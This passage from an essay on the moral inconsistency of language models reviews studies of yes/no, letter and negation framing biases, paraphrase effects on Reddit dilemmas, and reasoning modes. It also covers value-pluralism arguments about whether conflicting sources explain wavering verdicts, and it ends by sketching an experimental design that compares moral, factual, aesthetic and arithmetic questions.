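Huang then asked both questions again with the instruction "answer with no or yes" in place of "yes or no". Changing the order reverses a bias toward a position but not a bias toward a word, so half the sum of the two values of b gives the effect of the word, and half the difference gives the effect of the position. Sonnet 4.5's b was −0.91 with "yes" first, and the published components imply about −0.49 with "no" first. The word effect is therefore −0.70 and the position effect is −0.21. Both biases favored "no" when it came last, but when it came first, the position bias favored "yes" and partly offset the word bias.

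Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar total, −0.74, split almost equally between the word (−0.40) and the position (−0.33). Every Claude model with a sizable position bias in this test favored the last option, while the two Gemini models favored the first. Some models' preferences reversed with other answer labels, so an experimenter can't measure a model's position bias once and subtract it from every other result.

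### Answer labels and the preference for affirming

Changing the order cannot separate the word "yes" from the act of affirming, so Huang replaced the words with letters. In some prompts A meant yes and B meant no, and in others the reverse. Combined with the two questions and the two orders, this gave eight versions of each item.

Letters, which researchers often use as a neutral alternative to words, introduced their own bias in Claude Opus 5. With reasoning off, the model favored the letter B by 0.32, regardless of which answer B stood for. The bias almost disappeared when Huang used the numbers 1 and 2 instead.

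The most surprising result came from GPT-5.6-Luna. With reasoning off, it scored only −0.08 on the ordinary approve/oppose comparison, which would make it one of the least biased models in the study. But on the lettered questions it scored +0.42 for affirming, the highest of any model, which means it affirmed about 71% of the time, whichever letter meant yes. A consistent model would affirm exactly half the time, because if it says it approves of an act, it must also deny opposing it.

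A balanced yes/no test can miss such a bias because "yes" is the affirming answer in every version. If a model tends to affirm but also to avoid the word "yes", the two tendencies can cancel. The test then gives a score near zero, as it would for a model with no bias. Huang doesn't establish that this happened with Luna. The lettered format might also have created or strengthened the preference for affirming.

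Another reason for caution about Luna is that its biases changed when Huang later repeated the experiment with a different way of reversing the question. The new questions asked about one course of action and then about the other, instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". Luna's preference for affirming fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, which Huang could not distinguish from zero, and a bias of −0.29 toward "no" appeared where there had been almost none. Sonnet 4.5 became slightly more biased toward "no" than before. The biases are real enough under each set of questions, but their size depends on the questions as well as the model, so I would not conclude from the +0.42 that Luna generally tends to agree.

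### Why contradictions cluster near ties

The same bias can produce many contradictions on one question and hardly any on another. Huang describes this with a formula for the probability that a model favors the rule-breaking course:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

θ is the stance. The susceptibility *m* is how much the question's format shifts the stance, upward in one form and downward in the other. The decisiveness *s* determines how sharply the answer changes as the stance moves past a tie, and a smaller *s* means a more decisive model. The function σ turns any number into a probability and maps 0 to 0.5.

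When *m* and *s* are both 0.2, the two forms give σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(−1) = 0.27 at a tie. At a stance of 0.8, they give σ(5) = 0.99 and σ(3) = 0.95.

| Stance θ | First form | Second form | Difference | Chance that one answer to each form conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 61% |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 5% |

The susceptibility is the same in every row, but its effect looks large near a tie and negligible far from one. The last column also shows why a raw count of contradictions can mislead. At a tie, random sampling alone would produce conflicting answers 50% of the time, and the format raises this only to 61%. The difference between the probabilities is therefore a better measure of the format's effect.

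A more decisive model contradicts itself less often overall, but its contradictions are more predictable. If *s* falls to 0.05, the two forms conflict about 96% of the time at a tie and only about 2% of the time at a stance of 0.4. Such a model can appear firmly convinced of opposite views, depending on how someone asks.

When Huang fitted the formula to the data, *s* ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. These differences did not come from the randomness setting, which was the same for every model. The fits also show that a low bias score can mean different things:

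- GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning off, was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed little word bias. This is the best evidence of robustness in the study, although a modest susceptibility would also fit the data.
- Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three dilemmas. Its low score says little about how it would behave on closer questions.
- Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had *s* = 0.03, so decisive that the dilemmas could not pin down its susceptibility relative to *s*.

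If a model is closer to evenly split on moral questions than on the non-moral questions they are compared with, it will contradict itself more often on the moral ones, even when it is equally susceptible on every subject.

Huang also used the values already fitted to Haiku 4.5 to predict its average biases on ten new dilemmas, before looking at its yes/no answers. The predicted word bias was −0.44 and the actual one was −0.49; for position, the figures were −0.37 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with a correlation of only 0.20 for the word bias. For position, assuming that the old average would hold worked better than the formula. The formula seems to describe the general pattern well but leaves out much of what makes one dilemma different from another. Some of that could be inherited conflict, but ten dilemmas are too few to say.

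### Verdicts in the model's own words

If the options yes, no, A and B all distort the answer, one solution is to let models answer in their own words. Huang asked models to state what they would do, and two other models then classified each decision. Both classifiers identified the same decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 responses, and they never identified opposite decisions in the same response.

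This is further evidence that neutrality does not explain a "no" to both questions. The models' choices also agreed well with the numerical ratings. The correlation between the two across dilemmas, calculated separately for each configuration, had a median of 0.87.

The near-perfect agreement between classifiers shows that the decisions were clear, but it doesn't show that a model made the same decision every time. Huang used 12 versions of the instruction, and the correlation uses each model's average over all of them, which could hide some contradictions. The result is still a problem for anyone who treats contradictory yes/no answers as evidence of a deep moral conflict, because much of the contradiction came from the format and the underlying leaning was fairly stable.

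### "Should" and "should not"

Adding "not" seems a simpler way to reverse a question than switching between "approve" and "oppose". Elkins and Chun used 14 dilemmas, including one about a repairman who could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. In one version, models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store", and in the other, with "He should not rob the store". They counted agreement with the first or disagreement with the second as endorsing the robbery.

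Across all the dilemmas, four small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters endorsed the action 24% of the time when the question used "should" and 77% when it used "should not". The same change in wording raised the rate from 25% to 34% for American commercial models and lowered it from 37% to 21% for Chinese ones. The shift could be much larger on individual dilemmas, such as the robbery, where the American models' endorsement rose from 40% to 98%.

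These answers don't show that the models nearly always favor robbery when someone forbids it. Someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required can reject both the "should" and the "should not" statement. This is unlikely to explain much, because human coders read 198 responses, including the models' explanations, and found only one that took that position. But they also found that of 102 responses that the simple agree/disagree count had classed as endorsements, 39 were not endorsements. In 25 of those 39, the explanation opposed the action. This may be partly because the prompt made models give their decision before their reasons.

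Elkins and Chun describe the small models as blind to negation. These models disagreed with about three-quarters of the statements with "not" and of those without it. They could have ignored the word "not" and so treated "should rob" and "should not rob" as the same statement. They could also have processed "not" correctly but tended to disagree with any statement. Distinguishing these explanations would take something like Huang's lettered questions.

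A companion audit, Elkins and Chun's *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), covered 23 models and 39,975 decisions on 14 scenarios. On average, the endorsement rate for the same action was 52 percentage points higher under the most favorable wording than under the least favorable. Small open models were about 2.2 times as inconsistent as commercial ones. Some of the sentences compared, such as "He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store", also add a goal and a condition. *Framing Instability* does not attribute differences on such sentences to negation alone, so the 52 points overestimate the effect of negation. Each audit used only 14 dilemmas, so the differences between subjects such as medicine and finance are also tentative.

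### Rewriting everyday dilemmas

Most real requests for moral advice are longer and messier than these test questions. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure consistency under paraphrase. The highest score among 11 models of the time was 0.681 out of 1. The paper is now mainly of historical interest.

The Reddit study is more informative here, though its four models are also no longer current. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite the posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites, and both judged that all 100 preserved the central conflict. There were five possible outcomes: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, everyone was, nobody was, or the model gave no verdict. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits retold the whole story in neutral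 language, in either the first or the third person. The researchers also changed the instructions around the story, as described below.

| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation first | Instructions moved | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
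| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

The researchers conclude that surface edits had little effect beyond the noise floor, which may slightly understate the effect. Their noise floor is the share of dilemmas on which three runs were not unanimous, whereas the flip rates measure how often a single new verdict differs from the majority of those three. With two possible verdicts, a new run differs from the majority between one-third and two-thirds as often as three runs disagree. The comparable noise floor would therefore be roughly 3% to 6%, so surface edits probably had a small effect.

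Point-of-view edits clearly had a larger effect than surface edits. In 38% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under every surface edit but flipped when the point of view changed. Verdicts were more likely to flip on dilemmas where a model's verdict already varied between repeats, as we would expect from Huang's formula.

### What changes when the narrator changes?

The point-of-view result is harder to interpret than the bias toward "no". The researchers suggest that models treat the narrator's perspective as a clue about the social situation. Sensible listeners do this too, because someone describing their own quarrel has reasons to leave things out.

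Another part of the study supports this reading. In one post, the narrator had tried to talk an anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea, and three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced the closing question, "Am I the asshole?", with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed the narrator. Across all the dilemmas, this kind of self-defense slightly increased the number of verdicts against the narrator. The models may have treated it as a sign of stubbornness, which is a reasonable but rather harsh inference.

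Sensitivity to such details is not a fault in itself. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed features of dilemmas that psychologists know affect people's judgments, such as by replacing anonymous hostages with the decision-maker's family. They averaged over question forms, option orders and repeats, which should remove most of the format effects. Nearly all of their 22 models became more willing to break a moral rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points, and so did the 132 people they surveyed. Someone who thinks we owe more to our families would call this good judgment.

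But suspicion of narrators can't explain most of the point-of-view effect. The original posts were already in the first person, yet first-person rewrites still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for third-person rewrites. Something other than the switch from "I" to "the main person" must have caused many of the flips.

One possible explanation is that both kinds of rewrite removed the forum's own language. A phrase like "Am I the asshole?" is a strong sign of where a post comes from, and a model that has read thousands of the forum's threads may well have learned how its members allocate blame. After the rewrites, models less often put all the blame on one party and more often blamed everyone or no one, as one might expect if the forum's language had been leading them to copy its members' rather blunt way of judging. If so, part of the effect is inherited, though from an internet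 forum rather than a moral tradition.

Ordinary brittleness is the other possible explanation. A surface edit changed one sentence or detail, while a point-of-view edit rewrote the entire post, giving a brittle model more chances to change its answer. The researchers also tailored some evaluation prompts to the story's format, so the instructions may have changed too.

An additional condition could help separate these explanations by rewording the whole post just as thoroughly while keeping the first-person narrator and the forum's vocabulary. If the flip rate fell to the level of the surface edits, the forum's language would be the likely cause. If it stayed above 20%, rewording alone would probably be enough to explain the flips. I think the source-cue explanation is plausible but untested, and the 24.3% should not count as evidence for either explanation.

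### Instructions around the question

The last three columns of the table show the results of changing only the instructions and keeping the story the same. Normally the model gave its verdict and then explained it. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions unchanged into the system message, which the software places before the user's message, changed 22.5%.

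The researchers conclude that such choices matter more than anything about how the story is told, but their evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks. The rates come from only 100 unedited posts, chosen so that four kinds of verdict were equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of fragile cases than the full collection. The effect of the instructions is large, but these figures can't show that it is larger than the effect of point of view.

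Removing the instructions altogether changed 55% of verdicts. Given just the story, models often offered sympathy and practical advice without blaming anyone. They blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases, down from 38.2%, and gave no verdict in 21%. Some of the changes arose because free text is hard to classify. Two people who sorted a sample of these responses into the five categories agreed only 66% of the time, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether the narrator was to blame.

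This seems to contradict Huang's finding that verdicts in a model's own words are clear and stable. The wording of the request probably explains the difference. Huang's prompts required the model to decide, while the Reddit posts without instructions left it free to avoid judging, which is often polite. A friend might likewise comfort you today and criticize you tomorrow when you ask for an honest opinion, without having changed their mind.

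### Does reasoning remove the contradictions?

If these contradictions come from hasty answers, more reasoning should reduce them, and sometimes it does. When Huang turned reasoning on, the approve/oppose bias moved toward zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, by 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and by 0.28 in Opus 5. Opus 5's stance on the dilemmas hardly changed. Reasoning mostly helped its answers express that stance better, as one would expect if the contradictions came from the format. Elkins and Chun found a similar improvement in Grok 4.1, whose inconsistency score fell from 0.47 without reasoning to 0.20 with it.

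Other models improved less, or in ways that a simple test would miss. Reasoning removed most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's position bias but left its word bias. Luna's approve/oppose score barely moved, while its hidden preference for affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Some models didn't reason even when the setting allowed it. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning on 96.5% of requests. In the Reddit study, 19.4% of verdicts still flipped across four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1.

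*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested whether turning reasoning on changes a model's verdict. Five models judged 100 scenarios three times with reasoning on and three times with it off. The majority verdict changed between modes on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of this is noise, since verdicts also varied between repeats in the same mode on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The amount of reasoning also differed widely, from an average of 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

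Madur's models were consistent on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios in both modes. That is encouraging, but with only ten pairs, one flip changes the rate by ten percentage points.

The models also had to name the ethical framework behind each verdict, choosing from a list that included utilitarian and deontological ethics. This label changed more often than the verdict in all five models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the label changed on nine scenarios and the verdict on one, so at least eight verdicts stayed the same while the label changed. The labels were noisy even within one mode, and a model may not describe its own reasoning accurately. Still, the fragmentation hypothesis holds that a model's verdict depends partly on which tradition a prompt calls up, and in these cases the model reached the same verdict while naming a different tradition.

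## Contested questions and conflicts of value

Researchers often test a model's morals with dilemmas, most of which are contested, meaning that informed people or sources disagree about the answer. They mostly test its knowledge with settled questions, which have one accepted answer. A model that contradicts itself more often on the dilemmas might do so because they are moral, or merely because they are contested.

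Factual questions can be contested too. Western reference works often credit Guglielmo Marconi with inventing radio, while Russian ones often credit Alexander Popov. A model trained on both could give inconsistent answers about who invented radio, even though the question isn't a moral one.

Suppose a model contradicts itself on 30% of contested questions and 5% of settled ones, whatever the subject. An experimenter who compares contested moral questions with settled factual ones will find that the model contradicts itself more often on the moral questions, by 25 percentage points, even though the subject made no difference. The model would be as consistent on settled moral questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, as on settled factual ones, such as which city is a country's capital.

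### Disputed facts in DynamicQA

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, tested whether models are less certain about disputed facts than about stable ones. Their dataset has 2,500 questions about static facts, which nobody had edited on the public database Wikidata, 2,495 about temporal facts, which editors had changed more than once, and 694 about disputable facts. To find the disputable facts, they searched Wikipedia's controversial articles for places where one editor had changed a word and another had changed it back. They discarded edits by anonymous users, who might have been vandals, and changes that hardly affected the meaning. A language model wrote the questions and people checked them. The checkers agreed only moderately (0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so genuine disputes are evidently hard to identify.

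The researchers sampled ten answers to each question from three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They grouped the answers by meaning and calculated a score called semantic entropy. The score should be low when a model keeps giving the same answer in different words, and high when the answers differ in meaning.

| Model | Static facts | Temporal facts | Disputable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
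| Llama-2 | 17.71 | 17.35 | 18.97 |
| Mistral | 11.49 | 11.74 | 12.42 |
| Qwen2 | 10.43 | 11.09 | 10.40 |

The score was 7% to 8% higher on disputable facts than on static ones in Llama-2 and Mistral, but no higher in Qwen2. This is weak evidence that contested facts make models' answers less consistent. Scores of 10 to 19 must also partly reflect how improbable each answer was, because an ordinary entropy over ten answers cannot exceed 3.3 bits. Long answers are less probable than short ones, so answer length can affect the score.

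The static questions are also a poor baseline because the models mostly didn't know the answers, even though the facts were settled. Without help, the models answered only 9% to 13% correctly, probably because most of the questions concerned obscure subjects. This ignorance could have raised the static scores and hidden part of the effect of disagreement.

When the prompt included a passage containing an answer, all three models gave that answer less often for disputable questions than for static ones. The rate fell from 85% for static questions to 65% for disputable ones in Llama-2, from 76% to 63% in Mistral, and from 68% to 59% in Qwen2. Models seem less likely to adopt a passage's answer when they have learned competing answers, although the two kinds of question also came from different sources and may have differed in difficulty.

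Later work has not replaced this comparison with a cleaner one. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), which restates the findings, still calls for new measures of conflict inside a model's memory. Pham and colleagues avoided the problem of ignorance by inserting the conflict themselves, using invented biographies. Over the final layers of GPT-2 XL, entropy fell toward 0 in the version trained on consistent biographies and rose toward 1 in the version trained on conflicting ones. An entropy of 1 corresponds to an even split between two or three answers, depending on the unit. In this small model, at least, conflict between sources was enough to produce a near tie.

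### Conflict, ignorance and vagueness

Marjanović and colleagues point out that missing information and competing information can both flatten a model's probabilities. A vague question can do the same. These causes can look identical in a list of answers, but they call for different remedies:

- **Conflict between sources.** The question of who invented radio is an example. The model has read plenty about it, and the writers disagree.
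- **Ignorance.** A model may give several birthplaces for a minor nineteenth-century mayor. The few documents that mention the mayor agree, but the model has seen too little of them to remember.
- **Vagueness.** "Is it wrong for a parent to read a child's messages?" could be about a child of six or of seventeen. People who would agree about both children may still answer the question differently.

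A copy of the birth record should supply the missing fact, and stating the child's age should remove most of the vagueness. Neither adding information nor making the question more precise settles who invented radio. The model may name Popov when the prompt mentions a Russian encyclopedia, then switch back to Marconi when it mentions a British one.

Moral questions often combine conflicts of value, uncertainty about the facts, and missing information. Two doctors may disagree about a risky operation because they weigh length and quality of life differently, because neither knows the patient's chances, or because nobody has told them what the patient wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), a conflict in people that is caused by ignorance is no evidence that values themselves conflict.

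### Queloz on systematic truth

Some philosophers think that values do conflict, and that a perfectly informed person would still face the conflict. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, draws out what this would mean for language models. The argument has four steps:

1. In many domains, truths form a system. They are consistent with one another, and some of them give reasons to believe others.
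2. A learner can in principle use these connections to fill gaps and correct errors in its training text.
3. Truths about values may not form such a system.
4. Models can therefore expect less of this help with values, which should make values harder to learn.

Queloz illustrates the first two steps with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid contains a single x. Suppose someone knows that the x is not in the first row, the third row or the right-hand square of the middle row. They can work out that the x is not in the third column even if they have lost the note that says so, and they can reject a false note that puts it there. A detective does much the same with witnesses who have agreed on a lie, because sooner or later the lie contradicts something the detective knows to be true. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has expressed similar optimism about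 AI, on the grounds that true things are connected and lies are not.

Krestnikov's experiments give the second step limited support. In one, each math problem came with one correct solution and four with random errors. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 36% of the total probability it assigned to right and wrong solutions, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. But Krestnikov also swapped names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Small models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text favored the true version of a new paragraph only 46% to 49% of the time, no better than chance.

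This result makes sense because consistent renaming leaves most of the connections between statements intact. Queloz anticipates the difficulty and suggests using trusted sources to choose between two equally coherent systems. That would work for geography, where there are atlases, but in ethics, people who disagree about euthanasia often also disagree about whom to trust.

The argument is also about what is possible in principle. Queloz thinks current models probably make only limited use of the connections between truths, since their training rewards it only indirectly. If so, those connections give them little help even with facts, and the gap between facts and values might be small in practice.

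Queloz's argument is about how completely a model can learn a domain, but it extends to contradictory verdicts. When sources conflict about a river's course, other geographical facts give a model some reason to side with one of them. There may be no such reason when sources conflict about liberty and equality, so a model could remain nearly undecided on more questions in morality than in geography. This would explain why a model hesitates, but it would not justify contradictory answers to "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", because those questions are opposites, or close to it, whatever the structure of moral truth.

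### Why pluralists expect values to conflict

Queloz's third step relies on value pluralism. Pluralists think that basic values such as liberty, equality, honesty and kindness conflict and are often incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit and no general rule ranks them. If so, claims about what we ought to do might conflict even when all of them are true.

In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, the pluralist Isaiah Berlin describes two people, one who believes in always telling the truth and one who thinks the truth can be too painful and destructive. Berlin says that they may be unable to reconcile their aims, and that such values may "clash within the breast of a single individual". This doesn't mean that one of the values is false. It also doesn't mean that every moral view is as good as any other, since a pluralist can hold that cruelty is simply wrong.

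Bernard Williams developed this view in essays such as *Conflicts of values*, which opens by crediting Berlin with the insight that we cannot eliminate all conflict between values without losing something of value. Williams's best-known evidence is regret. *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* (Blum, 2023) illustrates it with a mayor who builds a highway through a forest. The mayor may be right that the highway is best overall and still reasonably regret the loss of the forest. If everything valuable were an amount of one thing, the mayor would have chosen more of it, and it is hard to see what they would regret.

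Queloz contrasts conflicts between values with conflicts between factual beliefs. Someone who discovers that two of their beliefs about geography conflict has evidence of a mistake and should give up at least one of them. But a person may find that honesty and kindness conflict without having made a mistake, and even after choosing honesty, they still have reason to be kind, perhaps by apologizing.

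A model could represent a conflict between values without contradicting itself. Queloz describes Kaleido, a model that lists the values relevant to a situation and estimates whether each supports or opposes the act. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, it can list honesty on one side and the friend's well-being on the other. A model that approved of the lie in one conversation and condemned it in the next would be contradicting itself.

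Sometimes the best answer to a conflict is a compromise. In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) imagines a care robot whose patient has severe cognitive impairment and is violently resisting essential treatment. Sedation would prevent harm but threatens the patient's autonomy and dignity. Yaacov proposes minimal sedation with gentle guidance and reassurance. A model that can answer only "sedate" or "do not sedate" cannot recommend this, so it might have a sensible view even if it wavers between the two.

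### The monist reply

Monists think there is only one basic value, such as happiness. Blum explains that their main objection to pluralism is that nobody could rationally choose between conflicting values without a common standard. Some pluralists answer that wise people can see which value matters more in a particular case. Others, such as Ruth Chang, allow a common standard that contains several values. In Chang's example, a philosophy department must choose between a highly original candidate who knows little history and an unoriginal one who knows slightly more. The original candidate is clearly better as a philosopher, even though there is no exchange rate between originality and historical knowledge.

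Monists can also explain some regret. Thomas Hurka imagines a choice between giving five units of pleasure to one person and giving ten to another. Choosing the ten is right on a monist view, but the first person gets nothing, and one may feel sorry about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this isn't regret about a moral loss, because a monist of this kind thinks only the total matters morally. But it allows that Hurka may have explained why people feel regret.

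In *Do Values Conflict?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin makes a different argument against pluralism. He argues that liberty and equality seem to conflict only because people define them badly. If liberty is the freedom to do whatever one likes, a law against theft reduces it. But nobody thinks a would-be thief has lost anything they had a right to, so Dworkin concludes that the definition must be wrong. He prefers to define liberty as the freedom to use what is fairly one's own without violating anyone's rights. Equality, he says, allows differences in wealth that result from people's choices but not those that result from bad luck. Under these definitions, the two values support each other.

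Dworkin admits that someone might find better definitions that do produce a conflict. In *Justice for Hedgehogs, Conceptual Authenticity for Foxes*, Winter (2015) objects that putting coherence first risks neglecting what people care about in these values. Winter also argues that Dworkin is really an unusual pluralist, who accepts many values but denies that they conflict. According to Queloz's *The Dworkin–Williams debate*, Williams doubted that we could or should remove the conflict between liberty and equality.

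If Dworkin is right, Queloz's third step is doubtful, because one can reject it without reducing all values to one. But models learn from what people have written, and many people use the definitions that Dworkin rejects. A model could therefore learn people's disagreement about moral truth even if moral truth is coherent. Moral truth could also contain conflicts that everyone agrees exist, such as one between justice and mercy, and then a model would have no disagreement to learn. Evidence that models waver on contested moral questions is therefore poor evidence about whether moral truth forms a system.

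### How pluralism differs from fragmentation

Pluralists and MacIntyre agree that some moral disputes have no common measure. They can also agree about the history, and Queloz cites MacIntyre when describing our values as inherited from very different traditions. But MacIntyre blames the disputes on what modern people have lost, while pluralists think the values themselves conflict. On the pluralist view, hard conflicts would arise even within a single tradition that had lost nothing.

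Everyone in a hypothetical village belongs to the same church, values both honesty and loyalty to family, and can explain why each matters. If a constable asks a father there whether his son is the thief, the villagers might be deeply divided about what the father should say, and he might be divided himself, even though they all share one intact moral tradition.

If a model were trained only on the villagers' writing, a pluralist would not be surprised to find it almost evenly split on the father's question. The fragmentation hypothesis gives no reason to expect this, since the model would have learned from one intact tradition. MacIntyre could still accept that intact traditions have hard cases, but his thesis would then have to be that modern moral language makes such cases more common or much harder to resolve by argument.

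Real training text contains no such village, so the two explanations are hard to separate. If a prompt clearly invokes Catholic moral theology and the model still gives inconsistent answers about the father, pluralism could be the cause, but the model could also have learned from conflicted Catholic writers or simply be brittle.

### How source conflict and format bias combine

Huang's formula implies that anything that brings a model close to a tie also makes it more vulnerable to the format of the question. The earlier example values, a susceptibility and decisiveness of 0.2, show how the two causes interact. Suppose conflicting sources leave a model with a stance of 0, and sources in agreement would have given it 0.8.

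| Sources | Format bias | Difference in probability between two forms | Chance that one answer to each form conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Yes | 0.46 | 61% |
| Conflict | No | 0 | 50% |
| Agree | Yes | 0.04 | 5% |
| Agree | No | 0 | 4% |

Removing the format bias eliminates the whole difference of 0.46 between the two forms, and removing the source conflict eliminates 0.42 of it. These reductions add up to 0.88, nearly twice the original difference, because most of the difference occurs only when both causes are present. It therefore can't be divided into separate shares for each cause.

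The last column gives a different impression, because at a tie, random sampling accounts for most contradictions, with or without format bias. For the same model, an experimenter who counts contradictions would therefore mostly blame the sources, while one who compares average answers to the two forms might blame the format.

A single flip in a model's answer is even less informative. It could come from sampling alone. If the model was nearly tied between answers, ignorance, a vague question or a real conflict of values could have caused the near-tie just as easily as rival traditions. Repeating the question many times reduces the uncertainty about sampling but does not show what caused the near-tie.

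The interaction can also make a source cue seem to fix brittleness. If adding a few phrases typical of utilitarian writing moves the stance from 0 to 0.8, the model will give nearly the same answer to both forms of the question, even though its susceptibility to the format has not changed.

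## Designing a comparison across moral, factual, aesthetic and arithmetic questions

To separate inherited moral conflict from brittleness, an experimenter can ask a model equivalent versions of each question on several subjects and compare how often its answers change in each subject. No single non-moral subject is enough for the comparison, because each differs from morality in more than subject matter.

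### Choosing the comparison subjects

Arithmetic has one agreed set of rules. If a model gives two different answers to the same sum, at least one is wrong, and conflicting traditions are very unlikely to be the cause. Of the four types of question, arithmetic therefore comes closest to measuring brittleness alone.

A model can calculate a product, but it has to remember the capital of Australia from its training data. If it changes its answers more often on settled facts than on arithmetic, some of the inconsistency probably comes from imperfect memory.

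Disputed facts add conflict between sources without adding moral content. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses 1,094 factual questions built from 402 conflicts between published claims, and sorts the conflicts by cause. Some exist because the fact changed over time, and others because the sources define or measure it differently. A more precise question might remove both kinds of conflict. The best match for a moral dispute is a direct disagreement, in which sources simply report different things. An experimenter should check that a model knows both claims before using such a question as a control, because complete recall on direct disagreements averaged only 18% across 32 models.

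Aesthetic questions ask for an evaluation, as moral ones do, so they can show whether a model has trouble with evaluation in general. But they can't supply a baseline for pure brittleness, because criticism has rival schools too. A critic who judges paintings by line, color and composition may dismiss a canvas that another admires for its politics. A follower of MacIntyre might even argue that art criticism has its own inherited remnants.

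Some aesthetic questions are more contested than others. *Multimodal LLMs Can Reason about Aesthetics in Zero-Shot* (2025) describes comparing the *Mona Lisa* with *Guernica* as harder than comparing students' drawings of porcelain vases, all drawn with the same technique. The comparison can therefore include both settled and contested questions for every subject except arithmetic.

In the examples below, every prompt asks, "Do you agree with this statement? Answer agree or disagree."

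| Subject | Settled | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | It is wrong for a nurse to steal a sleeping patient's ring. | It is wrong for a doctor to give a dying patient a fatal dose at the patient's request. |
| Factual | Canberra is the capital of Australia. | Guglielmo Marconi invented radio. |
| Aesthetic | A choir sounds better when its members sing in tune. | *Guernica* is a greater painting than the *Mona Lisa*. |
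| Arithmetic | 17 × 24 = 408. | (none) |

The expected answer to every settled statement here is "agree". A real set would need an equal number of false statements, such as "17 × 24 = 418", so that a model biased toward agreeing does not appear knowledgeable.

The common format matters because other differences between the questions could be mistaken for an effect of morality. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) measured how strongly individual components inside models affect their evaluative answers. In one small Llama model, the average effect was 2.25 times as large on moral phrases as on descriptive ones. But the moral phrases ended in "is morally", while the descriptive ones had other endings and their own lists of answer words. When the researchers compared moral phrases with other evaluative phrases in the same format,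 the ratio fell to 1.03. They can't tell whether the endings, the answer words or the descriptive content produced the original gap.

### Subtracting the noise floor

The noise-corrected rate is the flip rate between equivalent forms minus the noise floor. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that a model gives a particular verdict under two forms of a question. One answer to each form will conflict with probability *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁). Two answers to the same form will conflict with probability 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) for the first form and 2*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) for the second, and the noise floor is the average of these. Most of the terms cancel in the subtraction, leaving:

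noise-corrected rate = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For example, if a model condemns an act with probability 0.8 under one form and 0.4 under the other, the forms conflict 56% of the time. Exact repeats of a form conflict 40% of the time on average, which is the noise floor. The corrected rate is therefore 16%, the square of the difference between the two probabilities. If both probabilities were 0.5, the forms would conflict half the time, but so would exact repeats, and the corrected rate would be zero.

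The cancellation works only if the experimenter counts conflicts the same way on both sides, between pairs of single answers. It also requires a good estimate of the floor. *Exact on Paper* (2026), a study of whether software shortcuts change models' answers, compared three runs of the same requests and found that pairs of runs differed on 0.74% to 1.83% of items. It recommends at least three runs, since a single pair may show unusually few or unusually many differences.

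The floor differs between models and rises when a model is almost evenly split between answers, so an experimenter should measure it for each model and question rather than use the arithmetic floor to correct the moral results.

Refusals need their own rule. A model that refuses every version of a question never contradicts itself, so a model that refuses the hardest moral questions could look very consistent about morality. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) treats the noise on a question as undefined if the model gives fewer than two valid answers.

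### Crossing morality with disagreement

The central comparison crosses whether a question is moral with whether it is contested. The noise-corrected rates below are invented, and the non-moral rows combine factual and aesthetic questions.

| | Contested | Settled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 24% | 6% | 18 points |
| Non-moral | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Moral excess | 4 points | 1 point | 3 points |

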